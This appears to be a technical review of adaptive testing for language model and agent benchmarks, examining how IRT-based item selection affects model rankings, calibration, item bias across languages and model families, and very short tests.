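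Across nine combinations of dataset and metric, the average Kendall's τ was 0.75 for the adaptive method, 0.71 for a fixed set of informative items and 0.62 for random items. The adaptive method was best on four combinations, the fixed set on four and random selection on one. With four models in each ranking, swapping two adjacent models changes τ by 0.33, and results varied widely between groups of models. The 0.04 difference between adaptive and fixed selection is therefore too small to show that either is better.

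The comparison also mixes several effects. The researchers scored the fixed set by its average result and the adaptive tests by estimated ability. Their software also chooses which model to test next, not only which item to use, and it gives more items to closely ranked models and to models that are cheap to run. This allocation probably doesn't explain the higher τ, because τ was 0.78 when every model received as many adaptive items as the most-tested model in its group.

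In another test, the researchers calibrated on three model families and ranked one model from each of three others. The adaptive method's τ averaged 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set and 0.58 for random items. The paper concludes that adaptive selection works better on unfamiliar models. But the adaptive method's entire lead over the fixed set comes from two metrics on TruthfulQA, where the fixed set ranked the models in roughly reverse order. On the other seven combinations of dataset and metric, the fixed set averaged 0.90 and the adaptive method 0.78. With only three models, the test is weak evidence for either method, though the TruthfulQA result is a reason for caution about fixed sets.

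The adaptive software can also report that two models are tied. It called 51% of pairs ties, about twice as many as the full data supported, and ordered 99% of the rest correctly. Its advantage over random selection shrank as the budget approached full evaluation.

### Medical questions calibrated on students

The medical study starts with much better estimates of question difficulty and discrimination than the others, based on the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. Its 2,815 questions come from a private Chinese exam bank. The researchers gave 38 language models both the whole bank and an adaptive test, which stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate reached 0.3. The two ability estimates correlated at 0.988, although the adaptive tests used only about 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank.

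Adaptive selection may not be the main reason for the result. The questions in this bank are much alike, with discriminations close to 1 and difficulties mostly within 0.4 of the average. For a model of average ability, about 40 randomly chosen questions would give the same precision. Adaptive selection should help more with very strong or very weak models, because most of the questions are too easy or too hard for them. The researchers compared adaptive with random selection in a simulation of 3,600 examinees, with abilities spread evenly over a wide range. The simulated answers followed the IRT model exactly, so the comparison could show only a difference in precision.

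The real models also ranged from half a billion to more than 120 billion parameters, and so wide a range raises any correlation. The researchers tested the IRT assumptions on the students' answers, but a question that is hard for students may be easy for a language model, so these tests don't establish that one difficulty scale fits both.

Even a correlation of 0.988 with the full bank doesn't determine how well the short test predicts results on other benchmarks. If the full bank correlated at 0.70 with another medical benchmark, the adaptive estimates could correlate with that benchmark at anything from 0.58 to 0.80. This range comes from the earlier formula for two rankings and a shared target, which also holds for ordinary correlations. The researchers did compare the scores with LLMEval-Med, a separate benchmark of clinical scenarios, to check that they reflect medical knowledge and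 not just skill at multiple choice. To learn what selection contributes to that agreement, they would need to compare how well adaptive and random tests of the same length agree with LLMEval-Med.

### One agent, tested again and again

She and Lin studied a Meta agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers regularly run a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours. The researchers collected 574 runs over 52 days, used the first 287 for calibration and tried to reproduce the results of the other 287 with fewer questions. Each run tests some version of the agent's models, prompts and tools, so the ranking compares versions of one system.

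One of the two adaptive methods uses the Rasch model, following a procedure that Truong and colleagues published in 2025, and the other estimates several abilities. Both predict the result of every skipped question and add the predictions to the real results. The two fixed subsets in the table use a similar prediction. One takes questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty, and the other groups questions that past runs passed or failed together. Random selection uses the plain pass rate. The figures are Kendall's τ between each method's ranking and the ranking from the full benchmark.

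| Questions | Random | Fixed, by difficulty | Fixed, by past results | Adaptive, Rasch | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.426 | 0.431 | 0.566 | 0.323 | 0.575 |
| 50 | 0.661 | 0.700 | 0.766 | 0.570 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.819 |
| 200 | 0.829 | 0.859 | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.894 |
| 300 | 0.875 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.933 |

The comparison with random questions changes both selection and scoring, so it can't show which one helped. The fairest way to judge selection is to compare the Rasch adaptive test with the subset spread by difficulty, because both use the Rasch item values and predict the skipped questions. The adaptive test was much worse with 50 questions, about as good with 100, and better with 200 or more. In Fluid Benchmarking, by contrast, adaptive selection helped most in the shortest tests.

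With 10 to 50 questions, the Rasch adaptive test did worse than random selection. This may be because the Rasch model ignores differences in discrimination, and so treats good questions the same as ones whose results are mostly luck. She and Lin don't test this explanation. The adaptive version that models several abilities beat random selection at every length, but it did not always beat a fixed subset. A subset chosen by grouping questions by past results gave a higher τ with 50 questions, and a simpler score from the same kind of subset reached 0.611 with only ten.

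She and Lin deployed the subset spread by difficulty, partly because it lets developers compare versions of the agent question by question, although the best adaptive method was more accurate. The same subset worked reasonably well on 299 runs of five other agents without recalibration. At 100 questions, a simple weighted score from the subset had a τ of 0.816 across all five agents' pooled runs, but only 0.334 within one agent's 51 runs, about the same as for random questions. They did not try adaptive testing on these other agents.

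### Why long adaptive tests match the full benchmark so well

A τ of 0.92 with 300 questions is less impressive than it sounds because those questions make up 58% of the benchmark. The short and full results share all of those answers, including any that were right or wrong by luck. Adaptive selection benefits particularly from this overlap.

If an agent's ability is known exactly, the only uncertainty left in its full score comes from the questions it has not yet taken. Their total variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of answering a question correctly. In the Rasch model, *p*(1 − *p*) is also the question's Fisher information, so the software runs the questions with the least predictable results first and leaves out the easily predicted ones.

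In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, an agent has a known 50% chance of passing each of 50 questions and a known 95% chance of passing each of the rest. Running the 50 unpredictable questions leaves the full score uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 questions. Running 25 of each kind leaves a standard deviation of 2.7. The unpredictable questions therefore give a much better estimate of the full score, but neither selection adds information about the agent's ability, because its chances of success were already known. A lucky pass on an unpredictable question counts towards the full score on this benchmark but doesn't help predict the score on another.

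Another of She and Lin's results fits this explanation. They tested a caching method that doesn't estimate ability. It reuses the usual result for questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past week, and runs the rest. When it ran 57.6% of the benchmark, its τ was 0.915, almost the same as the Rasch adaptive test's 0.920 with 57.8%. The comparison was not quite even, because the cache used fresh results every day while the adaptive test kept its original item values. Still, much of the adaptive test's agreement with the full benchmark could come from running the unpredictable questions.

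Krumdick and colleagues avoid this problem by checking predictions only against answers that the software never sees. Adaptive selection still did better than fixed selection in their short tests. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the agent study of a benefit beyond the original benchmark, although, unlike the agent study, it does not report rankings.

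## How could adaptive selection change what a ranking measures?

When a benchmark tests several abilities, or some items suit certain models better than others, adaptive selection can change which model ranks higher as well as how precisely the models are measured. The new ranking may hold better or worse on other datasets.

### A different mix of skills

Suppose a benchmark has 700 knowledge items and 300 reasoning items. Model A correctly answers 80% of the knowledge items and 50% of the reasoning items, while model B correctly answers 60% and 75%.

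| Share of knowledge items in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| 30% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

Model A leads whenever knowledge items make up more than about 56% of the test, so it leads on the full benchmark.

Now suppose the reasoning items have a discrimination of 2 and the knowledge items 1. A reasoning item then gives up to 1 unit of Fisher information, and a knowledge item up to 0.25. The software will choose a reasoning item over even a perfectly matched knowledge item if the reasoning item's difficulty is within about 1.3 of the model's estimated ability. A 50-item adaptive test could easily contain only reasoning items, and B would win.

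IRT scoring corrects for difficulty but not for the mix of skills. If every reasoning item has difficulty *b*, then, ignoring the prior, A's 50% gives an ability estimate of *b* and B's 75% gives *b* + 0.55, so B leads by 0.55 whatever the value of *b*. On knowledge items alone, A would lead by 0.98.

Fixed tests that favour informative items, such as metabench, can shift the mix of items in the same way. With adaptive selection, the mix can also differ between models. If the reasoning items are mostly hard and the knowledge items mostly easy, strong models will get more reasoning items and weak models will get more knowledge items. The ranking then partly compares one model's reasoning with another's knowledge.

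Hofmann and colleagues found a case in which a single ability scale hid a model's weakness. Amber-6.7B becomes less truthful during pretraining, and its performance on TruthfulQA falls, but its estimated ability rose when the team fitted one scale to all six benchmarks. In effect, the IRT model emphasised the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. The team gave each benchmark its own scale in the main experiment. It doesn't say how much of the error came from selection and how much from scoring.

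The same thing could happen on a smaller scale within MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects. The paper doesn't report which subjects the adaptive tests drew on. Statistical models that assume several abilities didn't consistently fit a single benchmark better than those that assume one, which suggests that any such effect is modest. However, the 102 language models used for calibration may be too few to detect it.

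Li and colleagues recommend that shortened AI benchmarks use content quotas, as human exams do. In the example, a quota would require 35 knowledge items and 15 reasoning items in every 50. The quota makes the test less precise. With perfectly matched items, a test with this mix would need about 105 items to collect as much information as 50 reasoning items. Quotas also require someone to label each item's skill and decide on the right mix.

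Even then, a quota controls only which items appear, while IRT scoring gives more weight to more discriminating items. If A and B take the same 35 knowledge and 15 reasoning items, their weighted totals are 43.0 and 43.5, so B still leads. Random IRT has the same weakness because it uses the same scoring. To keep the benchmark's mix, a tester could estimate a separate ability for each skill and combine the estimates in fixed proportions.

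### Random sampling with a correction

Another remedy is to let the software favour some items but correct the score afterwards. If item *i* has a known chance π*ᵢ* of appearing in the test, the corrected estimate of accuracy on all *N* items is

(1/*N*) Σ *uᵢ*/π*ᵢ*,

where *uᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum covers the items the model answered. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces this correction, called inverse-probability weighting, to survey statistics of the 1950s.

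In the example, suppose the software draws 60 of the 300 reasoning items and 40 of the 700 knowledge items. Without correction, A scores 62% and B scores 69%. Each reasoning item had a 20% chance of selection, so it counts as 5 items, and each knowledge item counts as 17.5. With these weights, the expected scores return to 71% and 64.5%, and A leads again. Weighting makes A's score somewhat less precise. Its standard error is about 4.8 points, compared with 4.3 for a sample of the same size with the full benchmark's mix of items.

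The correction needs every item to have some chance of appearing. Fluid Benchmarking always selects the most informative item, so most items have no chance, and weighting cannot account for them. A tester would have to reserve part of the test for random draws. Very small chances also make the results noisy, because an item with a 0.1% chance of selection counts as 1,000 items when it is drawn. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) reports large errors in one method because it picked a cluster of items first and then an item within it, which gave some items tiny chances. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reduces the noise by also using predictions based on earlier models' answers.

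These methods exist for language models, but they aim to recover accuracy on the full benchmark. They can therefore undo shifts in content that improve a ranking as well as those that make it worse.

### Faulty items and unusual skills can look alike

Preferring discriminating items can improve a ranking by keeping out faulty ones, and Fluid Benchmarking almost never chose mislabelled items. Truong and colleagues report that statistical checks flagged about 8.8% of GSM8K items for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In their chart, removing these items lifts DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among 11 models.

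Removing items can't by itself explain the scores in that chart, though. DeepSeek-R1 rises from 80.9% to 94.6%, but even if it had failed every removed item, its score would have risen only to 88.7%. That would have placed it seventh against the other models' revised scores. Perhaps someone also regraded its answers. Faulty items can distort a ranking, but the seven-place jump is not a reliable estimate of their effect.

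Using discrimination to find faulty items can also flag good ones. An item can have low discrimination because its answer key is wrong, or because it tests a skill that few other items in the benchmark test. On a scale shared by all six benchmarks, some good truthfulness items would look faulty because generally better models did no better on them. Dropping a mislabelled item should help the ranking hold elsewhere, but dropping the benchmark's only truthfulness items could make it less likely to hold, so someone has to read the items to tell which are faulty.

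### Items that favour some models

Comparisons between groups of models are valid only if equally able models from different groups have the same chance of answering each item correctly. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests to evaluate AI, calls this condition measurement invariance. An item that violates it shows differential item functioning.

Suppose an item with a discrimination of 2 has a difficulty of 0 for most models but −0.5 for one family, perhaps because its training data covered the topic. At an ability of 0, most models have a 50% chance of answering correctly, while models in that family have a 73% chance. If δ is how much easier each item is for the family and *I* is the item's information, the family's estimated ability is too high by roughly

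Σ *I*δ / Σ *I*.

The error is 0.05 if such items supply 10% of the test's information and 0.25 if they supply half. Adaptive selection increases this bias if it chooses these items more often than a random draw would, and reduces it if it chooses them less often. Either is possible, since an item that favours one family may have low discrimination across all the calibration models and so be chosen less often.

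Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for patterns of this kind in the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. They placed models and items on a two-dimensional map and used the formula

log-odds of a right answer = θ + β − distance,

where θ is the model's overall level, β is the item's easiness, and the distance is between the model and the item on the map. The two-parameter model has no distance term, so it can't describe a model that is better than another at some items and worse at others.

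Items close together on the map often had the same correct answer. Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no answers, is an extreme case. A model called BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. On the whole task, they scored 49% and 51%. On a 50-item test with 30 "Yes" answers, BgGPT would score 60% and Hebrew-Gemma 40%, and with 20 "Yes" answers the scores would swap. Selecting items by Fisher information doesn't ensure a balance between the two answers.

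Two other models, a version of Phi-3-mini and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, had total scores only 14 items apart, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on doing better when particular answers were correct, and removed that part. The Phi model fell from 396th to 814th, and the Llama model rose from 344th to 97th. The median change across all models was 61 places.

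The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. Luo and colleagues also ran 17 models on items from four benchmarks, scoring either the letter of the chosen option or its full text. A similar adjustment to the letter scores lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. The study shows that the choice of items could change a ranking considerably, but it didn't test adaptive selection.

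In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested directly for differential item functioning. They gave about 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks, MGSM (grade-school mathematics) and Global MMLU. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the tested MMLU items were significantly easier or harder in translation than in English. These percentages exclude the most stable quarter of the items, which they used to link the scales. If none of those items shifted, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%. Because the study compared languages rather than model families, it shows that item values can change with the setting but doesn't show that items favour certain developers.

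Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. On MGSM, agreement between languages on the order of the items was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so noise probably isn't the main reason for the instability. This instability is a concern for adaptive tests because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination.

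The team then kept the half of the items that were most informative for an average model and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on the full benchmark. The table gives the median Spearman's ρ for models left out of the calibration. "Other language" means the team chose the items in one language and ranked the models on the full benchmark in another.

| Basis for choosing items | MGSM, same language | MMLU, same language | MGSM, other language | MMLU, other language |
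|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, Rasch model | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.877 |
| Difficulty, two-parameter model | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 0.795 |
| Difficulty and discrimination, two-parameter model | 0.953 | 0.831 | 0.962 | 0.777 |

Within a language, adding discrimination lowered ρ on both benchmarks, though on MMLU it stayed above the value of about 0.7 for random items. Across languages, adding discrimination made almost no difference on MGSM, and most of the loss on MMLU came from the different difficulty estimates. The perfect 1.000 is suspicious because each MMLU subject area had only about 67 items and the team kept half of them. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about relying on discrimination, but because every model received the same items, it isn't evidence that adaptive selection itself does harm.

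Dhar and colleagues recommend screening items individually and retranslating or removing those that shift. To screen for differences between model families, a tester would have to decide which families to compare and need enough models from each.

### Estimating several abilities

A statistical model that includes several abilities can represent some of these differences instead of putting them all on one scale. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) distinguishes the abilities a tester wants to measure from "nuisance" abilities that also affect the answers. For language models, a tendency to do better when the answer is "Yes" could be a nuisance ability, which the software would estimate but leave out of the ranking. This proposal is inferred from the theory of human testing, and the results from Luo and colleagues are a reason to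 check any such adjustment against an independent ranking.

Some direct evidence supports modeling several abilities. In She and Lin's study of a data-analysis agent, an adaptive test that did this chose questions to reduce uncertainty about the abilities it had measured least. With 100 questions, it predicted the full pass rate with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the Rasch version. Some of this gain may have come from including discrimination rather than from modeling several abilities.

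Measuring more abilities also means estimating more values. Li and colleagues attribute tinyBenchmarks' very poor statistical fit to estimating up to 15 abilities from 395 models. They report fit values from 364 to 647 on a measure where anything above 0.10 counts as poor, so the calculation itself may have failed.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested whether several abilities estimated on one task, combined with the text of each question, predict answers on another. Across 11 tasks, their software predicted answers to new questions from the same task well, but its accuracy on other tasks varied widely. Predicting which models would answer a given question correctly sometimes worked across tasks. Predicting which questions a given model would answer correctly was often little better than chance, even though Shang and colleagues reported the 90th percentile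 of their results rather than the average. An adaptive test needs this second kind of prediction to match questions to a model, so a tester can't assume that values learned on one dataset will help select the right questions from another.

To rank models by several abilities, someone must also decide how to combine them. In the earlier example, that decision again determines whether A or B comes first.

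### When models take different tests

An error in an item's estimated difficulty affects every model's score in much the same way in a fixed test, but in an adaptive test it affects only the models that receive the item. Suppose two models have the same ability, but the calibration overstates the difficulty of one model's items by 0.3 on average. That model's estimated ability will be about 0.3 too high.

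Independent errors in the item difficulties mostly cancel out. With 50 equally informative items and a typical error of 0.3 in each difficulty, the error in ability is about 0.04. Errors shared across items don't cancel, and they could occur if the software calibrates items in batches and then links the batches incorrectly. ATLAS calibrates in batches and links them, but all its calibration models answer every item, which makes the links more reliable.

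A rule that chooses the items with the highest estimated discrimination will also favour items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Suppose every item in a large bank has a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. The 1% of items with the highest estimates would average about 1.8. The standard error calculated for a test built from those items would be only a little over half its real size. A larger calibration sample reduces this problem.

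These errors matter because models may be tested on few of the same items. In ATLAS, two models' tests overlapped by 11% to 23% on average, depending on the benchmark. When Li and colleagues left Mixtral models out of the calibration, the error in those models' predicted accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for models held out at random. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping complete records of which items each model received, because different test paths make results harder to compare and reproduce.

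A direct check would be to give every model the same 20 core items and let the software choose the other 80. If the core and adaptive items ranked two models differently by more than chance would explain, the tester would have reason to suspect the calibration. If the core items carried half as much information as the others, the standard error would rise by only about 5%. But 20 items can detect only large discrepancies between two models, so the check works better across many models.

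### When new models are stronger than the calibration models

Items that no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, even though a stronger model might solve some of them easily and be unable to solve others.

Suppose two batches of unsolved items have true difficulties of 3 and 5, but the calibration estimates both at 4, and every item has a discrimination of 1. A new model with an ability of 4 would answer 73% of the first batch and 27% of the second correctly. Ignoring the prior, its estimated ability would be 5 from the first batch and 3 from the second. If the software chose between tied items at random, the order of the strongest models could depend on which items each happened to get. Giving all of them the same tied items in the same order would be fairer, but the test would no longer adapt to those models. ATLAS removes items that no model solved, which avoids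 the ties but leaves fewer hard items for stronger models.

It is less clear how quickly a calibration goes out of date for ordinary items. ATLAS's errors were larger on models released after the calibration period, and regression on fixed subsets predicted stronger models' scores badly. However, *RIDE* (2025), which studies how to make mathematics problems harder, found that the difficulty order of 2,000 items barely changed when five models were added to the original 35 used for calibration. But adding five models to 35 can't change the estimates very much, and at least two of the five were weaker than average.

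In She and Lin's study, adding older calibration data barely changed the error. With a fixed subset of 200 questions, calibrating on the last day's 14 runs gave an average error of 1.41 points, and calibrating on 287 runs from four weeks gave 1.40. The agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day, so this may not apply to new generations of models. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after major changes to an agent and running the full benchmark from time to time as a check.

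Answers from adaptive tests are not ideal for recalibrating items. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010), on human exams, cites an analysis by Stocking showing that strong test-takers provide the most information about the difficulty of hard items, but that the people most useful for estimating difficulty are of little use for estimating discrimination. Adaptive tests mostly give models items whose difficulty is close to their ability. If the finding also applies to language models, the models' answers would be better for updating difficulty estimates than discrimination estimates, so some models should still answer a broader set of items.

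New items cause a similar problem. Human exams often include unscored new items so that designers can estimate their properties, using ability estimates from the rest of the exam. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) explains that treating those ability estimates as exact makes the new items' discrimination estimates too low. A discrimination estimate that is 30% too low halves an item's apparent peak information, so adaptive software would rarely choose that item. Methods that allow for the uncertainty in ability reduce this bias.

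Recalibration can also move the scale. If the new calibration models are on average 0.5 better than the old ones, an unchanged model that used to score 1.0 may now score 0.5. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) recommends keeping item values fixed when comparing different groups of test-takers. For language models, this works only if those items haven't leaked into training data. A leaked item becomes easier for newer models, and keeping its old difficulty would make them look more able than they are.

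*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines a fixed scale with new items. It starts with anchor items, each answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time by at least one reference model. When a new model's ability falls outside the range of the reference models, the software generates items near the limit of that model's ability and adds them to the scale. This solves the shortage of hard items, but the tester still has to check that the generated items require the same skills as the originals.

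### Very short tests

In a very short test, the prior has a strong influence. With a standard normal prior and *I* units of information, a model with ability θ gets an estimate of roughly

θ × *I*/(*I* + 1).

The prior can change the order of the models in an adaptive test, but not in a shared fixed test, where the ranking depends only on their weighted number of right answers. Suppose one model has an ability of 2.0, but its items give only 2 units of information because the bank has few hard items. Another has an ability of 1.7, and its items give 5 units. Their estimates would be about 1.33 and 1.42, so the weaker model would rank higher.

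Early answers also have a large influence, because a lucky or unlucky one leads the software to choose items for the wrong level, and a very short test may end before the software can correct the error. Very short adaptive tests of language models did well in Fluid Benchmarking but badly in She and Lin's Rasch version.

One remedy from human testing is to choose the item that should leave the least uncertainty across all plausible abilities, instead of the most informative one at the current estimate. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* reports a comparison in which this reduced the error slightly, from 0.0569 to 0.0528. Selection took 23 microseconds per item instead of 12, a negligible increase next to the time a language model needs to answer.

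Ending each test at a target standard error instead of after a fixed number of items would deal with the prior more directly. If every model's test provides the same amount of information, the prior shrinks all the estimates by the same proportion and doesn't change their order. But the strongest models would need longer tests, and if the bank doesn't contain enough hard items, they would reach the maximum length before the target standard error.
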